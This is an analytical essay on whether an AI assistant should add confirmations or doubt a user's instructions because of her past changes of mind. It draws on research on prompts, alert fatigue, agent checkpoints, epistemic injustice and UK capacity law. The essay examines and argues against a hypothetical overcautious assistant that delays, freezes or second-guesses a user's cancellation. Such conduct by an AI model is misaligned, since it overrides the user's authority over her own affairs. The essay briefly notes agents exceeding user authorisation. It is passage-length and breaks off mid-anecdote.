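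Some respondents argued that customers should manage the risk themselves, or that operators should restrict the function only for certain people. The Commission answered that vulnerable gamblers might be the least likely to choose a restriction or keep it in place. It also had no evidence of operators stepping in for individual customers, although the industry had recognised reversed withdrawals as an indicator of harm for many years. Letting operators decide risked treating customers inconsistently and failing to protect the most vulnerable.

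The Commission relied on research, its own casework and accounts from people who had experienced gambling harm. It acknowledged that the favourable feedback on the temporary measure was not a formal evaluation, so the ban is weak evidence about how well a record predicts. It is better evidence that a useful predictor need not lead to treating people differently. The function brought customers little benefit, and it required delaying payments even to those who never used it. Once the Commission had decided that the function was harmful, it did not need to work out who was likely to misuse it.

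The ban is also an awkward precedent for extra confirmations. It protects the first instruction, to pay out the money, and makes that instruction easier to carry out. A design that copied it would cancel Maya's gym membership promptly and make it harder for her to rejoin. Few people would want that, because rejoining a gym is not usually a sign of trouble. The reason for protecting the first instruction is the harm gambling does to people, and a count of reversals isn't evidence of similar harm in other domains.

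### A timetable system that noticed its own mistakes

Software has long adapted to a user's recent history. TOOT, built at AT&T Labs in the 1990s, gave train times in response to spoken requests. Speech recognition was poor, and a system that repeatedly misrecognized a city or a time could take the conversation far off course.

In *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System*, Litman and Pan tested a version of TOOT, a spoken dialogue system, that let users change how it conducted the conversation. They had 20 people carry out four tasks each and found that this version generally did better than one with a fixed approach. In *Predicting and Adapting to Poor Speech Recognition in a Spoken Dialogue System* (2000), they had TOOT make the change itself. During a dialogue, it predicted whether it was having trouble recognising the user's speech, and it changed its strategy if it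 predicted trouble. A summary of the research, *Predicting and Adapting to Problematic Dialogues*, gives more explicit prompting as an example of such a change. Instead of asking an open question, a system might ask only for the departure city.

The rules for spotting trouble came from earlier dialogues between people and machines. They used only information available while the system was running, including features of the sound and the dialogue so far. They predicted problems significantly better than simpler methods. The evaluation of the adaptive system also supported the approach.

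TOOT is the nearest precedent for an assistant that becomes more careful with a particular person, but its record measured the system's errors rather than the user's changes of mind. Exchanges failed because the software could not follow the user's speech, and the extra prompts were meant to address that. The record also covered only the current dialogue. Litman and Pan noted that performance varied widely between users and between dialogues with the same user, which is a good reason not to carry the record of one bad conversation into the next.

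The same approach would suit Maya's meeting, which the assistant moved to the wrong day. If it has misread several of her dates, it should repeat the date to her before it changes her calendar. Asking whether she is sure would not catch a misread date, since she was sure the first time.

### Chrome's quieter notification requests

Google's Chrome browser uses a record of what people decide. Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues (2021) report in *“Shhh...be quiet!” Reducing the Unwanted Interruptions of Notification Permission Prompts on Chrome* that websites' requests to send notifications accounted for 74% of all permission prompts in the browser, and that users granted only 12% of these requests on desktop computers and 23% on Android. In response, Chrome introduced a quieter prompt. On desktop computers, it replaces the box over the page with a small notice in the address bar, which users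 can click or ignore.

*Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) reports that any of three conditions triggered the quieter prompt in the 2021 design: the user had denied three requests in a row within 28 days, the site was among the 5% whose requests users granted least often, or the user had chosen quieter prompts in the settings. Only the first relies on an inference from the individual user's behaviour. The Chromium Blog explained that a site in the second group would return to ordinary prompts once more people accepted its requests, for example because its developer had improved how it asked.

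Google compared quieter prompts with ordinary ones in an experiment with 40 million users. With the quieter prompts, the average rate of denials fell by up to 30%, while the rate of grants fell by 5%. Many people therefore no longer had to refuse something they did not want. The drop in grants probably includes some people who overlooked a quiet request they would otherwise have accepted, which is a small drawback. These averages alone do not show how much of the benefit came from individual histories and how much from the low-scoring sites.

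The arithmetic suggests that individual histories may have contributed little. If every desktop user granted 12% of requests, about 68% of users would turn down or ignore any three in a row. (Outright denials are rarer, because people can also dismiss a prompt without answering.) With a prior worth 20 requests, as in Maya's example, three refusals would lower the estimated chance of a grant only from 12% to about 10%. Chrome could rely on such a short record because guessing that a user would refuse was already fairly safe. With Maya, the safe guess goes against her record of reversals, because even at an estimated 16.7% chance of reversal she will most likely keep to her decision.

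The researchers later considered fixed triggers of this kind too crude. *Don't Interrupt Me* describes a machine-learning model that uses context to determine whether to quieten a prompt. Google has deployed the model in Chrome, where it runs on the user's device. The researchers also surveyed about 13,100 people about their attitudes to the change.

Chrome's record measures settled preferences. Someone who has refused notifications from three sites has given the same answer three times, and Chrome makes its later requests less insistent. A record of reversals shows where people departed from their earlier answers, so it is a poorer guide to what they will want next. An assistant could still use Chrome's method. If Maya had approved every cancellation she was asked to confirm, the assistant would, by the same reasoning, make its next prompt quieter, whatever she had done about newsletters.

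## When an extra confirmation is worth its cost

Maya's record raises the estimated chance that she will reverse the gym cancellation to 16.7%, but that alone isn't enough to decide whether the assistant should ask her again. Asking takes up her time, and it helps only if the prompt would make her stop and undoing the cancellation later would be a real nuisance.

### From expected utility to a rule

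In 1999 Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, worked out when software should act for a user whose goal it can only infer. He used expected utility, which weights the score of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability. He tested the approach in LookOut, an email assistant that decided when to help schedule a meeting. In a university lecture on proactive systems, Mutlu calls Horvitz's approach the foundational framework.

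LookOut could open the calendar or leave it closed, and the user might or might not want it open, which makes four outcomes. If *p*(G) is the probability that the user has the goal, the expected utility of acting is

*p*(G) × *u*(act, goal) + [1 − *p*(G)] × *u*(act, no goal).

The expected utility of doing nothing has the same form, with the utilities of the other two outcomes. The software should act once *p*(G) exceeds the value at which the two expected utilities are equal. If opening an unwanted calendar is three times as bad as leaving a wanted one closed, that value is 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. Horvitz also included a third option, asking the user, which tends to be best at middling probabilities, when the software is unsure what the user wants.

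Maya has already said what she wants, so the assistant only has to choose between cancelling at once and asking first. Let *p* be the chance that she will reverse the instruction if the assistant simply carries it out, *r* the chance that a prompt catches the reversal in time, *L* the cost of undoing the act later, and *c* the cost of the prompt. Acting at once has an expected cost of *pL*. If the assistant asks first, Maya pays *c* every time, and the reversals that slip past the prompt still cost *L*, which makes *c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. Asking is cheaper when

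*c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L* < *pL*, which simplifies to *p* × *r* × *L* > *c*.

### Where Maya's record changes the answer

Suppose a prompt takes Maya 10 seconds. The example uses 17% for *r*, roughly the share of dangerous commands that testers caught early in a session in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That test didn't involve changes of mind, and there seems to be no comparable figure for them.

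For an average user, with a 10% chance of reversing, the prompt saves time on average when undoing the act would take more than 10/(0.10 × 0.17), or about 588 seconds. For Maya, with a 16.7% chance, the threshold is about 353 seconds. Her record therefore changes whether the prompt is worthwhile only for acts that would take between about six and ten minutes to undo.

Resubscribing to a newsletter takes a minute, so the assistant should ask neither Maya nor her neighbour before unsubscribing. If rejoining the gym carries a £40 fee and Maya values her time at £15 an hour, *L* is 9,600 seconds, which is far above the range, so the assistant should ask everyone before cancelling a membership. A dinner booking that would take eight minutes on the phone to restore falls within the range, so the assistant should ask Maya but not her neighbour before cancelling it.

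Even inside the range, using the record saves very little time. Asking Maya about the dinner booking takes 10 seconds and saves her an expected 13.6, a net gain of 3.6 seconds. The gain is largest at the top of the range, where it is still under seven seconds per instruction. Different assumptions about *c* and *r* move the range, but its upper end is always 1.67 times its lower end, because 16.7% is 1.67 times 10%. At 3 seconds a prompt, for example, the range runs from 106 to 176 seconds.

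The calculation also leaves out the chance that a prompt will put someone off an act she would have been happy with. If one in a hundred prompts did this to Maya, and she needed ten minutes to sort it out each time, the average time lost per prompt would rise from 10 to 16 seconds and her break-even from 353 to 565.

### What a prompt can catch

A confirmation can prevent a reversal only if the reason for the reversal already exists when the prompt appears. Maya rebooked her hotel because her flight changed after she booked, so no prompt at the time of booking could have helped. For the meeting, the assistant had misread the day, and a prompt that showed the day would have given her a good chance of noticing. When she cancelled the newsletter, she presumably wanted to, and she may have needed a few weeks without it to learn that she missed it.

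So *r* is an average over very different cases. It also depends on how the confirmation is worded, since "Are you sure?" would probably not have caught the misread day. If a high *p* comes mostly from changed flights, the assistant has no reason to ask for confirmation, because *r* is zero for those reversals.

Both Maya and her neighbour should get one prompt before the gym cancellation, so her record could only justify an additional one. Someone who has just approved "Cancel your membership?" will almost certainly approve it again ten seconds later, so the second prompt has an *r* close to zero unless it contains something new, such as the rejoining fee. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the prompts as independent. If each had an independent 17% chance of catching a reversal, the rule would recommend 19 prompts in a row for Maya, and 16 for her neighbour, before the next one stopped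 being worth ten seconds, and nobody would want that many.

### Prompts that people stop reading

Habituation lowers *r* further. The best recent figures come from a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which traditionally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with it in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran.

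Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which an automated check replaces most of the prompts. The check blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that the check allowed.

Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in showing that people review prompts badly. The testers also had little to lose, because the code wasn't theirs. The fall from 17% to 5% is also uncertain. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. Testers who approve everything quickly get through more prompts, so careless testers may have been overrepresented among those who reached 50. Some of the others may just have been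 tired. Still, attention probably fell at least somewhat over 50 nearly identical prompts.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93% and described the problem as "approval fatigue". A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention, because most of the commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. It is more telling that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. People evidently do object when a prompt contains something to disagree with, which a line of code in the middle of a task rarely does.

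The earlier post is also franker about who benefits from removing prompts. For someone who carefully reviews every action, it says, auto mode is "arguably a regression". The automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. (This 17% has no connection with the testers' 17%.)

If extra prompts reduced Maya's attention to the 5% level, her break-even would rise from 353 to 1,200 seconds. The estimate of her chance of reversing depends on how much users really differ, and the table shows the result for each estimate. The break-evens use unrounded estimates and a 10-second prompt.

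| Chance of reversal | Break-even if prompts catch 17% | Break-even if prompts catch 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (average user) | 588 seconds | 2,000 seconds |
| 11.0% (users hardly differ) | 537 seconds | 1,826 seconds |
| 16.7% (users differ moderately) | 353 seconds | 1,200 seconds |
| 26.7% (users differ a great deal) | 221 seconds | 750 seconds |

The neighbour, who has seen few prompts, would still be at 588 seconds. A prompt would be worth showing to the neighbour but not to Maya for anything that takes between ten and twenty minutes to undo, even though Maya is more likely to reverse her decision. The prompts meant to protect her would have made her less safe. The harm is greatest where a prompt matters most. The single prompt before the gym cancellation saves her an expected 272 seconds at 17%, but 80 seconds at 5%.

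This is close to a worst case, because a programmer may answer 50 prompts in an afternoon, while Maya might not see that many in months. Anthropic measured attention within a session, so its figures don't show whether attention recovers overnight.

### Alert fatigue in hospitals

Clinicians have long used software that warns them about drugs and reminds them of recommended care, and they override many of these alerts. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish two mechanisms of alert fatigue that people often treat as one. One is cognitive overload, which comes from the amount and complexity of the work and from the effort of telling informative alerts from uninformative ones. The other is desensitisation, which comes from seeing the same alert repeatedly.

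Overload and desensitisation could both affect Maya, but they call for different remedies. If she is overloaded, the assistant could wait for a quieter moment to ask. If she is desensitised, waiting won't help, and the assistant has to ask less often or ask something different. Adding the same "Are you sure?" to all her instructions is very likely to desensitise her.

*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews research on devices that alert staff when a patient's readings look abnormal. Of the 48 studies that examined alerts, 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. Staff tended to respond less when alerts were frequent and often wrong, and in some hospitals nurses switched alarms off. At a reversal rate of 16.7%, five out of six confirmations based on Maya's record would interrupt an instruction she was going to stand by, so they would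 be wrong about as often as a poor alarm.

A missed alarm on a hospital ward can kill a patient, so staff have a strong reason to stay alert. If even they stop responding to alarms, people confirming newsletters and dinner bookings are unlikely to be more attentive. But nurses receive far more alerts than any assistant would plausibly send.

Timing also matters. In the interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. But they valued alerts that saved them time or reminded them of something easy to forget.

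### Choosing the moment to ask

An agent's task often has many steps, and the agent could ask for confirmation after any of them. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Should Users Check?* that Horvitz's model covers a single decision, whereas a mistake early in a long task can spoil everything after it. At CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, they presented a model of when to ask for confirmation.

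The study began with observations of eight people using existing agents. When a result was wrong, participants typically reviewed the steps from the beginning, found the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end to check.

The model calculates the expected time for the steps between the user's last check and a possible next checkpoint. It starts with the time the user spends checking the result. If the result is right, only the remaining steps are left. If it is wrong, the model adds the time to find the first mistake, correct it and redo the work, averaged over the steps where that mistake could have occurred and weighted by probability. A computer can then work backwards from the end of the task, storing the best next checkpoint for each possible starting point. Frequent checks waste time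 when the agent is reliable, but so do rare checks when it isn't. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete ten steps without a mistake only about 35% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with checks along the way and once with a single check at the end. Checking along the way cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 (81%) preferred it. Most disagreed that the checks disrupted their work.

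Checks along the way cut the time needed by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but added 4.5% when it went wrong late. Each check was also 38% quicker on average, because the user had fewer steps to think about. A short prompt about something recent may therefore take less than the flat 10 seconds in Maya's example.

This is good evidence for checking partway through an error-prone task. It is weaker evidence for the exact schedule, because participants compared it only with checking at the end, and a simple rule such as "check halfway" might have worked as well. Six of the seven runs each participant supervised contained a mistake, which is a lot even for the unreliable agents the researchers had in mind, and a more reliable agent would need fewer checks.

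The model covers the agent's errors, not the user's reversals, so one can't simply put Maya's 16.7% into it. It treats every step before a successful check as correct from then on. That is reasonable for agent errors such as a misclicked date, but a person who changes her mind may reject a step she approved five minutes ago. The model also counts only time, as the simple rule does here, although Zhou and colleagues suggest adding money, risk and emotional burden later.

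However, they do allow for a track record. The system could start with a general estimate of how reliable each step is, then raise it when the agent succeeds and lower it when the user has to correct something. The estimate for Maya uses the same kind of counting. As the agent's record improved, the user would see fewer prompts.

### Learning how one person wants to be asked

Most of the quantities in the rule differ from person to person. *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* proposes FABLE, a separate policy for each user that learns that person's preferences from their reactions.

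FABLE records the task type of each request and scores the request from 0 to 1 on risk, ambiguity, need for memory and need for outside information. The surrounding system then supplies a list of permitted actions. In the largest version, an action combines one of five ways of using memory, one of six ways of getting information and one of six response styles, for 180 combinations. "Confirm first" is one of the response styles.

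FABLE gives every permitted action a score with three parts: a fixed default, a fixed cost, and a term for what it has learned about this user. In the researchers' reference settings, when the risk is above 0.65, "confirm first" gains 0.20 and a direct response loses 0.12. Confirming always has a cost of 0.08, while a direct response has none. If costs count in full, confirming scores 0.12 for a risky request and a direct response scores −0.12. For a safe request, confirming scores −0.08 and a direct response scores 0. Other things being equal, a new user would therefore get confirmations only before risky actions.

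The learned term starts from what the user first said about her preferences, which FABLE treats as evidence that her later reactions can outweigh. In a method called Thompson sampling, FABLE keeps a range of plausible values for each preference, draws one set of values at random, and picks the action that scores highest. The randomness leads it to try actions she may or may not like and learn from her reactions.

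After the action, FABLE receives one score between −1 and 1 for how things went. It subtracts what the default and cost predicted, then moves its estimates towards the difference. The score gives no direct information about actions FABLE didn't take, but it can still change their estimates because actions share parts. For example, if Maya dislikes a confirmation that followed a web search, FABLE also becomes less likely to confirm after searching her files.

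In a simplified example, a single bad reaction would usually be enough to make FABLE stop confirming. Suppose "confirm first" were the only thing it had to learn, and it used the settings from the researchers' test on maths problems. One reaction half a point worse than predicted would move its estimate from 0 to −0.4. Confirming before a risky action would then score −0.28, below the −0.12 for a direct response. The full system has separate terms for risk and for combinations of choices, and would spread the change among them.

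This is why mandatory confirmations have to stay outside the learning. Before FABLE scores any actions, the surrounding system removes those that would skip a mandatory confirmation. A large penalty on those actions would not be enough, because a lucky random draw could still outweigh it. The filter also limits what FABLE can learn. The researchers prove that FABLE cannot learn which kinds of memory a user prefers if she always keeps memory switched off, because it never compares them. By the same reasoning, it could never learn that Maya would rather skip a confirmation that is always mandatory.

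FABLE has no built-in count of reversals, so its effect on Maya would depend on how a company turned her behaviour into a score. She could get more confirmations because of her reversals, or fewer because prompts irritate her. FABLE stores a learned preference in lasting memory only when the evidence is strong enough that, if its assumptions hold, the chance of ever storing a wrong one stays below a chosen limit. Three reversals out of ten would probably not meet that standard.

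The main test measured preferences for concise answers or more explanation, not preferences about confirmations. It used two invented kinds of user, one with each preference, in simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop, a phone company and a bank. FABLE raised the match with the users' preferences from 0.435 to 0.717 on a scale of 0 to 1. Task success went from 60.8% to 62.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

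Most of the improvement came from the stated preferences FABLE started with. A version that never learned from reactions scored 0.693, almost as high as the full system, while one that learned but started without stated preferences reached only 0.553. The learning phase lasted only 20 tasks, and reactions might matter more over a year. Still, the result suggests that asking Maya how often she wants confirmations would work better than inferring it from her behaviour.

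A smaller test used all 180 combinations, with 20 invented people. In the later rounds, FABLE chose the right style of response 43% of the time in an object-handling task and 31% of the time in an online shop, compared with 30% and 27% for the fixed default. The researchers do not report results for "confirm first" separately, and none of these experiments involved real users.

### More history, fewer questions

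In one recent test, phone agents asked less when they had more of the user's history. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave the agents 130 incomplete requests from an invented user with 3,051 past events across 26 apps. A typical request is "Book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow." The agent can find the restaurant in the history, but it has to ask for the time and the number of people. A language model played the user and answered only what the agent asked.

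When the researchers gave agents more of the history, the agents asked fewer questions and a larger share of them were necessary, which is what memory should achieve. But agents did not get better at asking for details that only the user knew. The share of these details that one model, Qwen3.8-27B, asked about fell from 33.6% to 21.2%. Ning and colleagues read its reasoning and found that it often considered asking, then justified guessing instead or read too much into past behaviour.

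Even the best agent, Claude Opus 5, asked about only 44% of the details it needed from the user. The agents also personalised less well on ten tasks where the user's recent choices differed from an older habit, such as choosing aisle seats instead of window seats. They asked 2.3 times as many questions when the usual option was unavailable, so they seem to detect an obstacle on the screen more readily than missing information.

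These questions fill in missing details, whereas a confirmation checks an instruction that is already complete. The history also contained no note that the user often changed her mind, and such a note might have a different effect. The benchmark is still evidence against the assumption that more memory alone will make an assistant more cautious.

Ning and colleagues then told two agents to look for gaps and ask about them before starting. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 0.24 to 1.37 rounds of questions per task, and its success rate rose from 39.2% to 53.8%. More of its questions were unnecessary, but if each round takes the user 10 seconds, the extra questions save her time on average whenever a failed task would take up more than about 77 seconds. For Qwen3.8-27B, the threshold is about 68 seconds. Both are far below Maya's 353 seconds, though these questions may take longer to answer than a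 yes or no.

An extra confirmation is worth adding when the user's answer gives the agent information it didn't have. If Maya's gym lets her leave either immediately or at the end of the month she has paid for, the assistant can't tell from her record which she wants. It would have to ask anyone else in her position the same question, whether or not they often change their minds.

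## Scepticism towards a present instruction because of past ones

A confirmation, even an unnecessary one, leaves the decision about the gym with Maya. The assistant asks, she approves, and her membership ends. Scepticism, however, means giving less weight to whatever she says. If the assistant doubts her instruction because she has reversed earlier ones, it has the same reason to doubt her answer when it asks her to confirm.

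A sceptical assistant might delay Maya's cancellation overnight, or freeze her membership instead, based on a guess about what she will want in the spring. It might also fill in the gym's form without submitting it, or question her reasons by asking what has changed since she joined and whether she has tried going at quieter times. These actions are sceptical when the assistant takes them because of Maya's record, but it could take any of them for other reasons, such as a rule that holds every cancellation for an hour.

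Acting on a guess requires much better odds than asking a question does. Let *p* again be the chance that Maya will reverse the instruction and *L* the cost of undoing it, and let *W* be the cost to her if the assistant doesn't do what she asked. Disregarding her pays only if

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *W*.

Suppose rejoining costs £40, and an unwanted month of membership costs her £30 if the assistant doesn't cancel. At a 16.7% chance that she reverses her decision, ignoring her instruction saves an expected £6.67 and costs an expected £25. Even at 26.7%, the highest estimate for her record, it saves £10.67 and costs £22. Ignoring her would save money on average only if she were more than about 43% likely to reverse.

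The sums are less decisive for a short delay. If Maya gives the instruction the evening before the gym takes its payment, waiting overnight costs her the full £30. If the next payment is three weeks away, waiting costs her almost nothing, and even a small chance of saving £40 could outweigh that. An objection to the delay would then need a reason other than cost.

### Track records and authority

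People often judge what someone says by that person's track record. If a friend who is always late promises to arrive at eight, a sensible host plans dinner for later. The argument for scepticism applies the same reasoning to Maya: her instructions are evidence of what she wants, her earlier ones turned out to be poor evidence, and so the assistant should rely less on this one.

This argument confuses what Maya wants now with what she will want later. She wanted to be rid of the newsletter when she cancelled it and wanted it back when she resubscribed, so both instructions were accurate. The late friend was wrong about when he would arrive, whereas Maya never claimed that her wish would last. Her record may help predict whether she'll rejoin the gym, but it gives the assistant no reason to doubt that she wants to leave today.

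A record of slips would be different from a record of changed minds, because a user who often types the wrong date gives instructions that don't match her wishes even at the time. The assistant therefore has good reason to read the date back to her. This is still a confirmation, because her answer decides which date the assistant uses.

An instruction also exercises the user's right to decide, which a report of a wish cannot do. If Maya tells a friend she is tired of the gym, the friend learns something about her but has nothing to carry out. If she tells her assistant to cancel, she is exercising that right, and the assistant has a new reason to cancel. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *Essays on Bentham* (1982) that someone who gives a command intends it to replace the hearer's own deliberation about what to do. A hearer who treats the command as more evidence about what would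 be best has misunderstood it.

English banking law makes a similar distinction. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), fraudsters had tricked a customer into having her bank send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. The UK Supreme Court held that a bank must promptly carry out a customer's clear instruction and need not consider whether the payment is wise. The customer would not have given the instruction had she known the truth, but it was still hers to give. Since 2024 banks have been able to delay a payment when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A customer's habit of regretting her purchases would not count, because the grounds must concern the payment.

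A history of changing their mind can make a user's instruction weaker evidence of what they will want later, but it doesn't reduce the instruction's authority. Maya, for example, has the right to leave her gym even if she is bad at predicting her own wishes.

To justify overriding Maya, the assistant would need evidence that it guesses better than she does what is good for her, and a count of her reversals doesn't provide any. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) defends individual choice partly on the ground that people know their own circumstances and feelings far better than others do. One could object that this defence seems to give less authority to someone with a record of judging her own interests poorly. But Mill's argument compares her judgement with someone else's, and the assistant knows little about Maya's life at the gym beyond what she has mentioned. It has also made mistakes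 with her affairs, including getting the day of a meeting wrong.

The assistant still has to work out what she meant, and her history can help. If she has been discussing both the gym and a newsletter and then writes "cancel it", earlier messages may show which one she means. Once the assistant has used her history to identify the instruction, her past reversals are no reason to follow it less faithfully.

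### Whether doubting someone can wrong them

Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) is the best-known account of how giving someone too little credibility can be unjust. A credibility deficit occurs when a hearer believes a speaker less than the evidence warrants. Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice is the cause, and in her central cases the prejudice concerns the speaker's social identity. One example is Tom Robinson, the black defendant in Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whose truthful testimony an all-white jury refuses to believe. An innocent mistake about someone's reliability is not an injustice on her account.

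Maya's case doesn't obviously fit Fricker's account, because the assistant would doubt her for things she had done, and Fricker doesn't object to hearers who respond to real evidence of unreliability. But the assistant could easily give her less credibility than the evidence warrants, for instance by counting its own mistake about the meeting against her.

Prejudice could also enter when software summarises the record. There is an old stereotype that women can't make up their minds, and a language model trained on human writing may have picked it up. It might summarise the same three changes of plan as "often changes her mind" for Maya and "adapts quickly" for a man. There seems to be no published test of this, though a company could run one cheaply by comparing summaries of histories that differ only in the user's name.

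Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder go further than Fricker in *Doxastic Wronging* (2019), arguing that a belief can itself wrong the person it is about, regardless of what the believer does. In their opening example, a man with a long history of alcohol problems has been sober for eight months. He drinks nothing at a reception, but another guest spills wine on his sleeve. His wife smells it when he gets home, and he can see that she thinks he has been drinking. She has some evidence, yet he has reason to feel hurt, and an apology from her would make sense. Basu and Schroeder explain this by arguing that moral considerations affect how much evidence a belief needs, so his wife's evidence was too weak for this belief about him even though it might have been enough for a belief about the weather.

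Georgi Gardiner rejects this kind of explanation in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* (2018). She argues that if the evidence doesn't support a belief, the belief already fails ordinary standards of reasoning. If the evidence does support it, the belief is reasonable, and any moral fault lies in something else, such as how the believer acts or what she chooses to dwell on. On this view the wife simply jumped to a conclusion, since people can come home from a reception smelling of wine for many reasons.

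Basu and Schroeder can answer that the husband would still be hurt if his wife's evidence were somewhat better. That is true, but Gardiner can explain it too, since the husband might reasonably be hurt that his wife was so ready to suspect him. Gardiner's explanation also needs fewer assumptions, and it is enough for Maya's case. The evidence supports a one-in-six chance that Maya will reverse the instruction, which is far too low to support the belief that she will. Basu and Schroeder could accept that estimate too, because their argument is mainly about outright beliefs. A stored line such as "often changes her mind" makes it easy to go from the estimate to believing she will reverse the instruction.

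It is also unclear whether a sentence in a memory file counts as anyone's belief. If it doesn't, Maya's complaint has to be about what the assistant does with the sentence.

### Unwise decisions and the Mental Capacity Act

Care staff and courts in England and Wales face a more serious version of this problem when they suspect that someone can no longer make a decision for herself. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires them to assume that she has capacity unless someone establishes that she lacks it. Section 1(4) adds that they may not treat a person as unable to decide "merely because he makes an unwise decision".

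People acting in a professional capacity must have regard to the UK government's *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice*. One of its examples is Mr Garvey, who has had mental health problems in the past and plans to buy a camper van with £2,000 from his savings and tour Scotland in it for half a year. His nurse worries that his treatment will suffer. They talk it through, and because he clearly understands her concerns, the decision is his.

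Past decisions can still matter. Paragraph 2.11 of the Code treats repeated unwise choices that carry a serious risk of harm or exploitation as a possible warning sign, along with any single decision that is obviously irrational or out of character. Neither necessarily means that the person lacks capacity, but either might call for "further investigation" that takes past choices into account. The paragraph suggests finding out whether the person has developed a condition that affects her decisions, gives in easily to pressure, or needs more information about the consequences.

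Maya's record is nowhere near this threshold. Changing a hotel after a flight has moved is sensible, and none of her reversals put her at significant risk. Even a record that met the threshold would justify only an inquiry, and the person would still be presumed to have capacity until someone had shown otherwise. The assistant could follow that model by telling Maya about the rejoining fee, but not by freezing her membership on a hunch.

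The UK government's Code also limits how much past decisions count. Paragraph 4.30 distinguishes unwise decisions, which people have a right to make, from decisions that show a lack of understanding of the risks or an inability to weigh them up. Repetition adds to the concern when someone keeps making harmful decisions without understanding them, but not when they understand the consequences and keep choosing what others think foolish.

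A capacity assessment also concerns one decision, at the time it needs to be made. Mrs Arnold, another of the examples, has dementia. She can shop and check her change but gets confused about her investments, so her son takes over only the financial decisions she can't make. An assistant taking the same care wouldn't use a user's changes of mind about newsletters to judge their decision about a gym.

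Cyril, an elderly man with early signs of dementia, spends nearly £300 on fish from a door-to-door salesman. He had always been careful with money, so his daughter makes enquiries and finds that he has also overpaid his cleaner several times. She is worried because he is acting out of character. If Maya often changes course, though, another change is in character for her. By this reasoning, a sudden cancellation would be more surprising from the neighbour who never reverses anything.

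The main Code dates from 2007 and nobody has updated it since, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated*. The UK government's web page for the *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice* (2013) lists only changes such as the addition of a Welsh translation and, in October 2020, an accessible version. The government consulted on a new draft in 2022 but did not take it forward. In October 2025 it announced another consultation, after which it plans to lay a revised Code before Parliament.

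Professionals should depart from the Code where later court decisions have superseded it. In *Mental Capacity Act / DoLS Codes of Practice Update*, the barristers Ruck Keene, Butler-Cole and Allen (2025) list the paragraphs that are most obviously out of date, and neither 2.11 nor 4.30 is among them. One of their corrections strengthens the comparison with Maya. Under the Code, assessors look first for an impairment of the mind or brain, but the Supreme Court has since confirmed that they must first assess whether the person can make the decision, before considering any diagnosis.

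Changes of mind can count as evidence that a person lacks capacity when the person cannot settle on any answer. Ruck Keene and colleagues explain that a person who cannot communicate a decision lacks capacity to make it, and that courts have extended this to people who cannot express a stable preference. In such cases the assessor cannot know the person's real choice. They cite Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues (2021), who analysed 131 court judgments in *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice*.

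Some psychiatrists would give instability more weight. *Neuroethics and treatment without consent*, a paper on severe mental illness, criticises lawyers for accepting a decision made during a brief period of apparent capacity even if the patient then repeatedly changes it. On that view, all such decisions come from an unstable and unreliable mental state.

Both positions concern people who keep changing their answer to the same question. Maya has given one instruction about the gym and stuck to it. If she told the assistant to cancel, then not to, then to cancel after all, within five minutes, the assistant would be right to ask which she meant. Those three messages would justify asking even if the assistant knew nothing about the newsletter.

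Capacity law is an imperfect standard for assistants because the stakes differ. A finding of incapacity can take away someone's right to decide where she lives or how she spends her money, so the law needs a demanding test. An assistant that waits overnight takes away much less, which might seem to justify a lower threshold, but the harm it would prevent is also smaller, since the Act protects people from exploitation and the assistant would be protecting Maya from a £40 fee. People acting under the Act must also consider whether a less restrictive option would achieve the same purpose, and for most of the risks an assistant deals with, asking a question would.

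### Remembered text that changes behaviour without a rule

An assistant could treat Maya sceptically even if nobody decided that it should. Nobody appears to have tested whether remembering a user's past changes of mind has this effect. The evidence is about the effects of remembering other facts, including a divorce, a user's school days and a mental health condition.

Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing* describes how Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer and part-time city-council member, told his chatbot about his separation from his wife so that it would leave her out of plans for a trip. When he later asked for help with his schedule, it suggested that he might be stretching himself thin because of the divorce. When he complained about a frustrating day at work, it linked that stress to the divorce too. He told it he hadn't asked for its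 views on his divorce at every opportunity, but he said it "wouldn't let go of it".

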